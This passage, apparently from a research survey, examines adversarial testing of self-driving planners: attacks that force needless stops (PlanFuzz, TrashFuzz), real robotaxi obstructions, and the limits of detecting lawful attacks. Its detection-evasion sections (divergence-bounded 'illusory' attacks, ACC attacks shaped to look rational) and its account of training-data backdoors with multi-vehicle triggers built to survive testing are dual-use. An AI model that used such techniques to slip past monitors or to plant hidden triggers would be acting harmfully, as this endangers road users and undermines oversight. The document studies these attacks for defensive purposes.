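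Tran and colleagues use a reference driver before any planner has crashed. They simulate the Japanese driver model against thousands of possible positions and speeds of an oncoming car and mark the boundary where it first avoids a crash. In one U-turn scene, with the ego vehicle at 20 km/h and the other car at 10 km/h, the model crashes if the U-turn begins 15 m away but not if it begins 16 m away. If a planner crashes just on the avoidable side of this boundary, a driver who only brakes would have avoided the crash.

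They ran such scenes on Autoware, a version of Autoware with an added emergency brake, and six learned driving programs. The ego vehicle crashed in 176 of 426 runs. In every scene, at least one system avoided a crash, so the reference driver's standard was achievable. The emergency brake, which acts when the time to collision falls below 2 s, prevented all of Autoware's crashes in the U-turn scenes. In those scenes, the oncoming driver may well have been breaking the law, since a car making a U-turn must normally give way.

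### How good the reference driver should be

Avoidability can be too strict a standard. FREA, SaFeR and A2CoST accept a scene if any way of driving would have avoided the crash, even a perfectly timed swerve that no human would manage. A planner that fails such a test may still be safer than most drivers. Reference drivers in a simulator also know the exact position of every car. Blocked views explained 13 of the 28 groups of attacks that Acero found, and a reference driver that can see through a lorry would make some of those crashes seem avoidable even though a careful person would also have crashed.

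Comparing a planner with a human driver who only brakes can be too lenient. An automated vehicle needs no time to move a foot to the brake, monitors every direction at once and can steer into an empty lane. Judging it by a human delay of 0.75 s or more excuses crashes it could have avoided. Tran and colleagues defend braking as only a minimum that any system should meet.

The verdict also depends on when the reference driver takes over. Suppose the planner follows 5 m behind another car at 20 m/s, and that car brakes hard. A reference driver that takes over when the brake lights come on will crash, so the planner is excused. One that takes over ten seconds earlier will already have dropped back. The fuzzy model's proactive score corrects close following if the replay starts early enough, but the CARS replay never changes the ego vehicle's path, so the reference driver has to stay in a bad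 lane if the planner chose one.

Testers can discard a scene if even the best possible driving would not have prevented the crash. They can attribute a crash to the planner with some confidence if a driver who only brakes would have prevented it. Crashes between these two limits remain undecided, like manoeuvres that satisfy neither of the two formulas in the German project on vague traffic rules.

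The share of avoidable crashes depends on both the planner and the attack, so it is a poor score for a generator on its own. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a crash as avoidable if, at some moment shortly before it, the ego vehicle had 5 m of free space to the side or enough room ahead to stop by braking at 6.5 m/s². By this test, which allows no reaction time, 39.8% of the crashes were avoidable when CARLA's built-in traffic controller drove the ego vehicle and 84.1% when a learned planner did. A weak planner crashes even in easy scenes, which raises the generator's share of avoidable crashes.

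## Attacks that make the vehicle stop instead of crash

The tests of fault described so far start from a crash, which a tester can replay with a different driver. An attack that only makes the ego vehicle stop or give up a turn leaves no crash to replay. The attacker may have done no more than follow in the same lane, while the ego vehicle blocks the road and may be breaking a traffic law.

Developers have good reasons for the caution that makes these attacks possible. Wan and colleagues point out that a single fatal crash can bring lawsuits or force the sale of a business, even if the software was not mainly to blame. A planner that stops whenever a situation is unclear will seldom cause a fatal crash, but anyone who can make a situation unclear can stop the vehicle where they choose, such as outside a fire station or on a motorway exit.

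### Objects that should make no difference

Wan and colleagues built a tool called PlanFuzz to find such weaknesses. The attacker it simulates can only add the everyday objects and vehicles described earlier, or a pedestrian on the pavement. None of these may block the ego vehicle's path, because stopping for a box in the lane is correct driving. The tester has the planner's source code, since the tool is meant for developers.

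A simulator can detect a crash automatically, but it can't tell whether a stop was excessive. PlanFuzz therefore relies on *planning invariants*, which are conditions under which the planner should not give up its decision. Each one combines a driving situation, constraints on the surrounding objects and the behaviour expected of the ego vehicle. The invariant for following a lane is roughly:

```
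if    every static object is completely outside the lane,
      every pedestrian is off the road and not heading towards it,
      and every other vehicle either follows at a safe distance,
          no faster than the ego vehicle, or keeps to another lane
then  the ego vehicle must not stop
```

Wan and colleagues wrote eight invariants based on common driving norms for lane following, lane changes, junctions and parking. An invariant serves much the same purpose for a stop as a reference driver does for a crash. If its conditions hold, a sensible driver would have carried on, so a planner that stops is at fault. The conditions also require the attacker's car to stay in its lane and travel in the right direction, but there are far fewer of them than there are formalised German rules.

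### An empty lane that counts as blocked

For example, Apollo 5.0, released in 2019, checked whether a lane was passable by adding a 0.4 m safety buffer to every static object near the lane and measuring the width left between the buffers. If that width was less than the vehicle's width of 2.11 m, the code treated the lane as blocked.

Suppose a lane is 2.9 m wide and a box stands on each side of it:

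| Distance from each box to the lane line | Width left by the code's calculation | Lane counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m or more | 2.90 m | clear |
| 0.2 m | 2.50 m | clear |
| 0.1 m | 2.30 m | clear |
| Just outside the line | 2.10 m | blocked |

In the last row, the lane is empty, and a vehicle centered in it would have about 40 cm to spare on each side. On a single-lane road, the ego vehicle would stop and stay there. Wan and colleagues use a 2.7 m lane, the narrowest common in towns, which leaves only 1.9 m. The boxes don't have to be directly opposite each other, because the code combined objects up to 5 m apart along the road.

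Autoware, the other system they tested, had a buffer of 1.2 m, so the same attack worked on roads up to 4.35 m wide. In simulation the ego vehicle stopped about 10 m before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. The researchers also drove a car with a lidar sensor by hand along a marked lane in a car park, past a box and a rubbish bin. When they ran Autoware on the recording, it decided to stop in every frame. The error therefore occurs with real sensor data, although the software was not driving the car.

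### How PlanFuzz searches

PlanFuzz starts from recorded moments of simulated driving and adds objects with a genetic algorithm. It gives each object a random type, size and position, moves any object that breaks the invariant's conditions to a place where it satisfies them, and then gives pedestrians and vehicles a speed and a path. If a random change pushes a box into the road, the tool moves it to the far side of the road instead of back to where it was, so the search keeps exploring new layouts.

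The planner's output is a poor guide for this search. It remains "keep driving" as the boxes approach the lane and then switches to "stop", with nothing in between. PlanFuzz instead looks at the conditions in the code that lead to the stop decision and measures how close each one is to being met:

```
distance  =  sum, over conditions that directly control the stop decision, of
                 (steps from the condition to the decision)
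                 × (how far the condition is from being met)
           + a smaller weight × a similar sum, over conditions
                 that only affect values used in the decision
```

In the 2.9 m lane, boxes 0.2 m from the lines leave 39 cm more width than the vehicle needs, and boxes 0.1 m away leave 19 cm more. This margin shrinks as the boxes get closer to the lines, well before the planner's decision changes.

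PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find each weakness. Random placement within the conditions took 208 seconds, so the guidance sped up the search but wasn't needed to find any of the weaknesses. A general-purpose fuzzer, without the guidance or the conditions, found none in 24 hours. These comparisons started from moments where PlanFuzz had already succeeded, so they don't show how many weaknesses it misses elsewhere.

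### The nine weaknesses

All but the last of the nine weaknesses that PlanFuzz found can keep the ego vehicle from its destination. Seven were in Apollo (versions 3.0 and 5.0) and two in Autoware.AI 1.14:

| Situation | Software | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Changing lane | Apollo | A car following behind | Gives up the lane change |
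| Passing a stopped vehicle | Apollo | An object in front of that vehicle | Permanent stop |
| Passing a stopped vehicle | Apollo | Objects off the road | Permanent stop |
| Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian walking away | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Junction with a stop sign | Apollo | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop |
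| Following a lane | Autoware | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Cars in other lanes | Emergency stop |

Only one of these nine is likely to be a programming error. When Apollo checked whether objects blocked its view, it carried over some values from one object to the next, so two small boxes on opposite sides of the road could count as one wide obstruction. The other eight come from overly generous margins or wrong predictions of what other road users will do. At a stop sign, for example, Apollo waited for vehicles that had arrived before it. It counted anything within 5 m of a lane's centre as a waiting vehicle, so a parked bicycle could keep it stopped indefinitely.

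In another case, Apollo had to classify a vehicle blocking the lane as parked or queuing. If something stood in front of that vehicle, Apollo treated the vehicle as queuing and waited. This is sensible in a traffic jam, but a lorry unloading behind a cardboard box will hold up the ego vehicle until one of them moves.

Most of these attacks need no moving car, and the two that do most closely resemble the rule-respecting attacks in the rest of this literature. Attacks with boxes are less clearly lawful, since dumping rubbish at the roadside can itself be an offence.

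### The abandoned lane change

A car can stop the ego vehicle from changing lane just by following it. Before a lane change, Apollo checked for nearby cars in the target lane. It ignored a car only if the car's nearest side was more than 2.5 m from the centre of that lane.

Suppose both lanes are 3.55 m wide and the attacker follows in the middle of the ego vehicle's lane in a car 2.11 m wide. The near side of the attacker's car is then 2.495 m from the centre of the other lane. Apollo counted any car within 2.5 m of that centre as being in the lane, so it treated the empty lane as occupied, although the attacker was still 72 cm from the line. In 3.6 m lanes, the attacker would have to drive 5 cm off centre, towards the other lane, to have the same effect. If the attacker kept doing this, the ego vehicle would miss its turn, plan a new route and could miss the next turn too.

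Whether the attacker is driving lawfully depends on the following distance. The attack works from up to 8 m behind. Under the German half-speedometer rule, 8 m is enough only up to 16 km/h, and 50 km/h requires 25 m. Under the motorway formula of Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 8 m is enough even at 72 km/h. So the attack is clearly lawful in slow traffic near a junction, but at ordinary speeds a court could well regard it as tailgating.

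### Fixes and later versions

Wan and colleagues doubt that the eight design weaknesses are easy to fix. A smaller buffer would let the ego vehicle past the boxes, but developers may have chosen the existing buffer to prevent collisions. The researchers suggest a buffer that shrinks at low speed, when a vehicle needs less room, but leave its design to future work.

The seven Apollo weaknesses were still present in version 6.0, the newest when Wan and colleagues published. Their findings describe old code, since Apollo has had later releases and Autoware.Universe has replaced the Autoware version they tested. However, newer software still has the general problem, as shown by Autoware.Universe's needless stop at a green light, described earlier.

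### Rubbish bins placed by the rules

A later test of Apollo also used roadside objects but targeted perception instead of planning. *Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrashFuzz, which arranges bins, benches, trees and hydrants beside the road until Apollo 7.0 breaks a traffic law. The layouts must satisfy 12 placement rules drawn from Singapore's public works and tree-planting guidelines and from waste companies' advice. For example, bins must not block the road or footpath and must stand at least half a metre apart, and trees must be at least 3 m from a lamp post.

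These rules are hard constraints. Among random layouts, 56% of those with one object satisfied all 12 rules, but only 1.6% of those with seven objects did. TrashFuzz changes one object at a time, simulates the drive and measures how much the robustness value of each traffic law shifts. It continues from the change with the largest effect.

Apollo broke 15 of the 24 testable Chinese traffic laws, one more than LawBreaker had caused by changing how other road users behaved. In most cases Apollo hesitated or failed to proceed. It sometimes classified a bin as a pedestrian and waited for it to move, and it could classify two bins close together as a vehicle.

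Other layouts overloaded Apollo's traffic light recognition. Its output then stuck on red or yellow, so Apollo waited indefinitely, or on green, so Apollo drove through red lights. Each fault occurred in at least three runs, but an overload may depend on the computer as well as the software, and a production vehicle might have more computing power.

The added objects do not cause all the violations, since Apollo committed an average of 7 of the 82 possible kinds per run with no added objects, compared with about 20 with seven objects. Because the errors arise in perception, TrashFuzz also can't show whether the planning weaknesses from Apollo 5.0 remained in version 7.0.

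### People who obstruct robotaxis on purpose

People have obstructed robotaxis on public roads with much cruder methods. According to Cuthbertson's *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, a man in Denver used his car to block Waymo vehicles, put traffic cones around them and threw eggs at them. Waymo attributes to him at least 30 such incidents since it began operating there in September 2026, and it sought charges in seven.

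Denver prosecutors declined to bring charges and called it a civil matter. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, a spokesman said they did not believe a crime had been committed without damage, though his office was still collecting evidence of possible damage. In San Francisco, where there was damage, the District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) announced four counts of vandalism against one man. If openly boxing in a robotaxi brings no criminal charge, a driver who merely follows one closely is even less likely to face one.

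Some people stop the car by standing next to it. In January 2026 a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo, tried to lift it and threatened to kill the three passengers. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reports that the car did not move for about six minutes because Waymo's vehicles stop when a person is close. It drove off after bystanders distracted him. In Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes surrounded another Waymo, banged on the windows and demanded that the passenger open up. They left after about five minutes.

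Crowds have the same effect. In San Francisco in 2025, a group surrounded and climbed on an empty Waymo, and three of the company's cars stalled until police cleared the street (Wang, 2025, *Waymos stalled, confused in San Francisco*). After protesters set Waymo cars on fire in Los Angeles, the company suspended service downtown and paused it again during later protests (Fortune, 2026).

None of these is a rule-respecting attack in the sense used here. Most involved vandalism, threats or blocking the road, and none required a search algorithm to plan. They are evidence that people will exploit a robotaxi's caution, but not that anyone has done so by driving lawfully.

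### Stalls with no attacker

Robotaxis also stop without being attacked. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked streets and the company paused its service, according to The Independent's *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations*. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that several of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stalled in the middle of roads in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, and that police had to step in.

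A stopped car can do serious harm in the wrong place. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo stopped across a road in Austin delayed emergency responders on their way to a mass shooting until a police officer moved it. Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026) describes the delay as temporary.

Remote staff cannot always end a stall quickly. In 2021 a Waymo stopped beside construction cones in Arizona after a remote employee gave it wrong guidance. The car then drove away as the roadside assistance worker arrived. KESQ's *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse* (2021) reports that the passenger reached his destination about 20 minutes late.

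### More assertive driving

Ordinary drivers took advantage of cautious robotaxis before anyone planned an attack on one. The reporter Katherine Bindley told NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo would always let the other car go first. Fortune (2024) reported that Wuhan residents blamed Baidu's taxis for traffic jams and nicknamed them "silly radishes", partly because they drove slowly.

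Waymo has since made its cars what it calls "confidently assertive". In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), product manager Chris Ludwick says that cars disrupt traffic if they are too passive and that Waymo needed the change to expand in San Francisco. One of his colleagues argued in an interview reported by SFist (2025) that assertive drivers are also more predictable.

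Waymo's cars will now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery lorry, as a human driver would. Apollo's queue rule failed in much the same situation, but Waymo's software is separate, and the change does not show how Waymo's cars would handle a box in front of the lorry. Passengers and pedestrians have also noticed less welcome habits, such as changing lane without signalling. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025. Ludwick would not comment on individual incidents, so it is unclear whether the new driving style contributed.

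Waymo has not made its cars this assertive around people standing beside them. During the January attack in San Francisco, its support line told the passengers that it would not direct the car to drive away while someone was close by.

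## Whether lawful attacks are harder to detect

Waymo could trace repeated incidents in Denver to one man because he blocked its cars openly. When a driver makes a robotaxi miss its turn by following close behind, the recording shows only an ordinary car in its own lane. Researchers often assume that nobody would recognise such a recording as an attack. Schumann and colleagues write that attacks which follow traffic norms "cannot be trivially detected". Yin and colleagues call their attack stealthy partly because it stays within a car's physical limits, and Song and colleagues expect Acero's manoeuvres to look innocent. The researchers base these claims on the constraints and did not test them against a detector.

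### Who is looking

The answer depends on who is trying to detect the attack and what they have to go on:

| Detector | Evidence | Time to decide | What the attacker gains by obeying the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule monitor | Positions and speeds, checked against formulas | Immediate | Complete escape, if the monitor uses the same formulas |
| Anomaly detector in the ego vehicle | A few seconds of traffic, compared with a model of normal driving | Seconds | Only as much as lawful motion is also common motion |
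| Witness or police officer | One encounter, judged by eye | Seconds or minutes | No visible offence |
| Investigator | Logs of many trips, with number plates | Weeks or months | Little, if the same driver keeps appearing |

A rule monitor misses a rule-respecting attack if it uses the same formulas and thresholds as the attack search, because the search has already rejected every trajectory the monitor would flag. A monitor that uses different ones may still detect the attack. For example, the 25 m cut-in described earlier satisfies the German motorway formula but fails the RSS check, so a monitor built on RSS would flag it.

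Rule monitors also make poor attack alarms because ordinary drivers often break rules and set them off. A roadside officer can act on conduct that no specific rule mentions, because the general duty of care covers it, but still has to notice that something was wrong.

### The limit on any detector

There is a statistical limit on how well the other detectors can perform. Any detector is in effect a list of trajectories that raise the alarm. Its hit rate is the probability that an attack is on the list, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that normal driving is on the list. The *total variation distance* between attack and normal driving is the largest difference between these two rates that any detector could achieve.

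This distance is hard to calculate, but a related quantity limits it. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how much evidence an average observation provides. For each trajectory, divide its probability under one kind of driving by its probability under the other, and take the natural logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the trajectories that the first kind of driving produces. It is zero if the two kinds are identical. Together the two quantities give:

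```
hit rate − false-alarm rate  ≤  total variation distance  ≤  √(divergence / 2)
```

Suppose the divergence is 0.02 per encounter. The hit rate can then exceed the false-alarm rate by at most the square root of half the divergence, which is 0.1, or 10 percentage points. A detector that flags 5% of normal drivers would catch at most 15% of attackers.

Divergences add up over independent encounters. After 50 encounters with the same attacker, the total is 1.0 and the limit rises to √0.5, or about 71 points. At 100 encounters, the limit reaches 100 points and no longer rules anything out.

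These are upper limits, and a real detector may do worse. Suppose ordinary drivers leave an average gap of 30 m when they cut in, with a standard deviation of 10 m, and the attacker leaves 28 m on average with the same standard deviation. If both follow a bell curve, the divergence is exactly 0.02. The best possible detector then has a margin of 8 points after one encounter and 52 points after 50.

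A fleet operator can't use even that detector at its widest margin, because it would flag 24% of innocent drivers as attackers. If the operator tolerates one false accusation in 1,000, the detector catches fewer than 5% of such attackers after 50 encounters. It would need about 480 encounters to catch 90%.

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) turned this reasoning into an attack method in *Illusory Attacks*. Their attacker falsifies what an artificial agent observes, doing as much harm as possible while keeping the divergence below a chosen limit. In their simplest example, the agent's expected score is 1 without an attack, 0 under an ordinary attack and one sixth under a perfectly undetectable attack.

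The undetectable attack rearranges the agent's observations. The agent starts in state A a third of the time and in state B two thirds of the time. The attacker always reports A as B, and reports B as A half the time. The agent still observes A a third of the time, so the attack can't be detected from the overall frequencies.

### Lawful driving can still be unusual

Obeying the law does not make the divergence small, because only 36.6% of the vehicles in the German motorway recordings obeyed every rule tested. An attacker who obeys them all is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to have a clean record as a random vehicle from those recordings.

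Trips aren't independent, because some drivers are careful every day. If they were independent, ten clean trips in a row would favour the attacker explanation by a factor of more than 20,000. Adding up evidence over encounters works only if the model of normal driving allows for lasting differences between drivers, and the example with 50 encounters depends on the same assumption.

Lawful attacks may also be detectable because they stay unusually close to the legal limits, since an attack search tends to end just inside a constraint. Suppose 5% of ordinary cut-ins leave a gap within 1 m of the legal minimum. If an ordinary driver made 20 cut-ins, five or more would be that close in only about 1 in 400 cases. An attacker could avoid this pattern by leaving larger gaps at random, but those attacks would do less harm.

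Timing can also reveal an attack. A driver might brake hard no more often than anyone else, but only when a robotaxi is behind. A detector that only counts hard braking would miss this, much like the agent that counts A and B. One that also records which vehicle was following could find the pattern.

Unusual driving is also common without any attacker. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) describes a detector trained on 28,982 five-second scenes from a Los Angeles freeway. The anomalies it found included sudden braking, unstable following and abrupt lane changes. Many of those manoeuvres may have been lawful, and probably none was an attack on a planner, since the recordings date from 2005.

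### Detectors for altered trajectories

The most relevant measurements come from attacks that mislead a prediction module by slightly altering a vehicle's path. Jiao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*, generated such attacks on two collections of recorded city traffic, Argoverse 1 and 2. Attacks that pushed the forecast sideways counted only if the error exceeded 1.5 m, and those that pushed it in any direction counted only if the average error exceeded 5 m. The altered and original paths looked almost the same.

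The detectors had two seconds of motion to work with. The table gives the probability that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random normal trajectory, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect:

| Detector | Trained on examples of attacks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier using accelerations only | yes | 0.59–0.75 |
| Network trained to separate attacks from normal driving, using the map and nearby traffic | yes | 0.93–0.98 |
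| Simple models of normal driving | no | 0.54–0.64 |
| Model of normal driving that also represents intention and following distance | no | 0.77–0.83 |

Jiao and colleagues did not require the attacker to obey traffic rules, but alterations this small would seldom break one. The results therefore suggest that a software detector can find attacks that a witness and a rule monitor would both miss. The detector needs context, because accelerations alone were a weak sign of an attack.

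The best scores depend on training the detector on the same kind of attack it is tested on. When the network had trained only on sideways attacks, its score on the other kind fell from 0.93 to 0.89, and some simpler supervised detectors did much worse. The attacks also came from a known method that was not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who could test trajectories against the detector would probably find some that evade it.

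Scores like these also hide the number of false alarms. Jiao and colleagues report a second measure, the F1 score, at the setting where a detector catches 80% of attacks. For the best detector without attack examples, it implies that only 40% to 55% of alarms were genuine. (One supervised result, an F1 score of 0.99, is impossible at that setting, where the maximum is 0.89.)

Correct alarms would be much rarer on the road. Suppose one encounter in 100,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of normal encounters. A million encounters would then produce nine correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A planner could respond to each alarm by leaving a little more room, but an alarm alone would be too weak as evidence for an operator to accuse anyone.

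*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) addresses part of this problem. Its detector tracks prediction errors over time instead of judging each moment alone, so small pieces of evidence can accumulate within one encounter. It also adjusts its threshold to how noisy the errors currently are.

Bastola (2025), in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead infers what a driver seems to be trying to achieve and looks for unusual goals. The detector scored 0.90 on more than 14,000 simulated trajectories. This comes closer to detecting intent, but an unusual goal is not necessarily hostile.

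### Cruise-control cars that brake without reason

Other studies consider an attacker who takes over cars' adaptive cruise control and tries to slow the surrounding traffic without anyone identifying the compromised cars. Gunter, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Compromised ACC vehicles can degrade current mixed-autonomy traffic performance*, simulated traffic on about 3 km of a US interstate, with 1% to 4% of the cars compromised and braking at random moments. These cars braked at 0.25 m/s² for 5 seconds in a weak attack, 0.5 m/s² for 7.5 seconds in a medium one and 1 m/s² for 10 seconds in a strong one. The attacks cut average speed by up to 7%.

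The detector was an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal data and reconstructs unfamiliar data badly. It had only each car's speed over time, such as a phone might report. Gunter and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the worst reconstruction error in normal traffic, which keeps false alarms low:

| Traffic | Weak attack: hits / false alarms | Medium attack: hits / false alarms | Strong attack: hits / false alarms |
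|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.1% | 11% / 2% |
| Medium | 1.1% / 0.4% | 1.3% / 0% | 2.4% / 2% |
| Heavy | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% | 0% / 0.1% |

All this braking is gentler than 2 m/s², the level at which braking starts to count as abrupt under the German motorway formula. The strong attack slows a car by at most 10 m/s, so a car that starts near the permitted speed would also satisfy the formula on impeding traffic. A monitor for those two rules would therefore miss the strong attack in every kind of traffic, while the autoencoder caught 11% of the attackers on quiet roads. The autoencoder detected the same lawful manoeuvre more easily where fewer other cars were slowing down.

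Gunter and colleagues also varied the strength of the braking, up to 2 m/s², and its duration, up to 25 seconds. Harder and longer braking always raised the anomaly score. This is the closest that driving research comes to comparing restrained and unrestrained attacks. The study shows a trade-off between harm and detection, but it compares scores for one isolated car and does not measure detection rates.

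When one car was made to brake to a standstill on the motorway, the detector also flagged the cars stuck behind it. With data on every vehicle, the attacker could be identified as the car at the front of the jam, but when half the vehicles were missing, nobody could tell whether the attacker was in the data. An ego vehicle has the advantage of observing the positions of the cars around it, though larger vehicles may hide some of them.

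Li, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting stealthy cyberattacks on adaptive cruise control vehicles*, report much better detection. Their detector learned normal patterns of speed, spacing and acceleration from a simulated ring road with 20 cars. They tested it on random errors in acceleration, false sensor readings and delayed readings. With two seconds of data, it caught 100% of the attacks, as rounded in the paper, and 86% of its classifications were correct, compared with 61% for the 2021 autoencoder on the same data.

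The new detector also raised many false alarms. Of the cars it flagged, 78% were under attack. If half the test data came from attacks, as the figures imply, it flagged about 28% of normal driving, and the autoencoder flagged nearly 80%. With six seconds of data, the new detector's false alarm rate fell to about 18%. In Gunter and colleagues' test, the autoencoder never flagged more than 2% of normal cars.

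Li and colleagues also used a different attack, adding random acceleration errors with a typical size of at least 2 m/s² before applying the car's physical limits. That size is more than twice the braking in the strong attack of 2021. Their result therefore does not show that the later detector would catch the gentle braking that the earlier one missed.

### Attacks built to look rational

Wang (2024), in *An Analytical Framework for Modeling and Synthesizing Malicious Attacks on ACC Vehicles*, worked out which false sensor readings would keep a car's behaviour rational, meaning that it accelerates more when the gap is larger or the car ahead is pulling away, and less when it is already going fast. Wang also required that the attacked car not respond more strongly than normal to the gap or the relative speed, which makes it less likely to hit the car ahead.

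For the gap, the two conditions reduce to a limit on the error g, which depends on the true gap s:

```
perceived gap  =  s + g(s),      with   −1 ≤ g′(s) ≤ 0
```

When the true gap grows by 1 m, the gap the attacked car perceives can grow by only 0 to 1 m. A similar limit applies to the relative speed. In simulations with ten cars, errors within these limits disturbed the cars behind, and some created waves of slow traffic. Errors outside the limits made the attacked car stop for no reason or hit the car ahead.

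Wang did not run a detector on these attacks, but argues that avoiding irrational driving and collisions keeps an attack hidden, because both attract attention. This removes two obvious signs but does not make the driving statistically normal. In the most severe attack within the limits, the car perceives a tenth of its true gap and, with the published settings, begins by braking at about 1 m/s² although the road ahead is clear. Gunter and colleagues' detector caught 11% of the cars that braked this hard in light traffic, so "rational" attacks may be partly detectable too.

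### A diverted vehicle that drives normally

Detection can also focus on the ego vehicle's behaviour instead of the attacker's. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, diverted simulated autonomous vehicles to destinations that an attacker had chosen, and succeeded on 34 of 39 routes. The attack misled the vehicle's camera and did not rely on driving alone. To see whether passengers or bystanders might notice, the researchers compared diverted trips with normal trips along the same routes:

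| Measure | Normal | Diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Red-light violations | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Stop-sign violations | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Hard braking, average count | 97.5 | 43.6 |
| Steering reversals, average | 0.20 | 0.19 |

A monitor checking for rough driving would have detected nothing, and the diverted trips had less hard braking. The stop-sign difference may be chance, since two violations occurring at random among ten stops would both fall in the diverted group 22% of the time. In both violations, the vehicle stopped once but did not stop again before proceeding, which an observer could mistake for the rolling stop common among human drivers.

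The comparison leaves out the most obvious evidence, the route itself, because the normal trips were deliberately matched to the attacker's route. A passenger who knew the city, or a program that compared the driven route with the planned one, would have been more likely to detect the attack than any check on driving style.

### Triggers hidden in training data

A *backdoor* is a hidden response that someone plants in a model by tampering with its training data. The model behaves normally until a *trigger* appears. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses other cars' trajectories as the trigger. The paper defines each pattern in temporal logic as regions the cars must reach within certain times. In one pattern, two cars pass the ego vehicle simultaneously, one on each side. Each car may be driving lawfully on a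 US freeway, but German law generally forbids overtaking on the right.

In simulation, the tampered driving software failed to complete its trip in 56% to 100% of runs with the trigger, and in 0% to 34% without it. Untampered software failed in 0% to 23%. Chen and colleagues had also trained the model to ignore near misses, such as one car passing instead of two. Near misses caused failures in at most 13% of runs with this training, compared with 78% to 100% without it, so an ordinary test drive would have been less likely to expose the backdoor.

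The defences worked on the training stage, not on the road:

| Defence during training | Failures when the trigger should cause braking | Failures when the trigger should cause a sudden left turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Smoothing the recorded driving commands | 21–31% | 100% |
| Limiting the influence of unusual training examples and adding noise | 100% | 100% |

Smoothing probably works against braking because it flattens a sudden command, while a left turn combines steering and speed. Chen and colleagues say the other defence failed because the tampered examples did not affect training in an unusual way.

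They also tested software that learns only from recordings with a low safety cost, but the tampered recordings had low costs and passed this filter. Failure rates ranged from 71% to 92% with the trigger, compared with 35% to 48% without it. A filter for dangerous driving, like a monitor for unlawful driving, can therefore miss tampered recordings that contain neither.

A detector on the road might do better because the triggers are rare. In a rough count from US traffic recordings, Chen and colleagues found the two-sided pass in 0.13% of passing events and the other two patterns at rates of 0.10% and 0.065%. An attacker needs a rare trigger so that ordinary traffic doesn't set off the attack, and this makes the trigger statistically unusual even if every car obeys the law. But a city with a million passing events a day would see about 1,300 innocent two-sided passes daily.

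### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to have run the same detectors on rule-respecting and unconstrained versions of the same attack. In a similar comparison outside driving, Franzmeyer and colleagues found that attacks that limited the statistical difference between attacked and unattacked behaviour were significantly harder for automated methods to detect than existing attacks. A small study with people suggested the same. But their attacks limited this difference directly, whereas traffic rules limit it only as a side effect.

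A proper comparison would run the same search method from the same scenes against the same planner in closed loop, changing only the constraints on the attacker. The first version would have no constraints, the second would limit the attacker to physically possible and plausible trajectories, and the third would add an explicit list of traffic rules. The difference between the second and third would show the effect of the traffic rules alone.

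The tester would then have to compare attacks that do equal harm, for example by reducing the ego vehicle's time to collision by the same amount. Otherwise a lower detection rate for lawful attacks might only mean that the traffic rules had weakened them.

The normal driving in the test is equally important and should include rare but innocent manoeuvres, such as late exits and emergency stops, from the same roads as the attacks. If all the normal drivers are cruising in their lanes, almost any lawful attack will stand out. The detectors should include a monitor with different thresholds from the attacker's, a model trained only on normal driving and a panel of human drivers.

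Such an experiment would be practical in simulation. To reliably distinguish a 40% hit rate from a 50% one, a tester needs about 400 attacks of each kind. Measuring a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 takes at least 10,000 normal encounters, which would produce only about ten false alarms. The tester should also record whether each alarm came before the harm, because the planner can't use a later one.

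Existing results suggest that attacks that obey traffic rules would completely evade a monitor that checks those same rules, but that obeying the rules would help much less against a detector with access to the traffic context, though how much less is unknown.

### Repetition as proof of intent

Insurance fraudsters have long provoked collisions in which the victim appears to be at fault. In the American "swoop and squat", a car pulls in front of the victim and brakes, so the victim rear-ends it. In the British "flash for cash", a driver flashes their headlights to invite someone to pull out, then drives into them. The flash gives no right of way and leaves no evidence, so the driver who pulled out usually gets the blame.

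A single collision of this kind rarely proves anything, so investigators look for links between cases. British insurers set up the Insurance Fraud Bureau in 2006 to compare claims across companies, because one insurer may receive only one claim from a gang. The same passengers, addresses or phone numbers in several supposedly unrelated crashes suggest a scheme. In New Orleans, federal prosecutors have charged dozens of people over collisions staged with lorries, and participants who pleaded guilty helped explain how the scheme worked.

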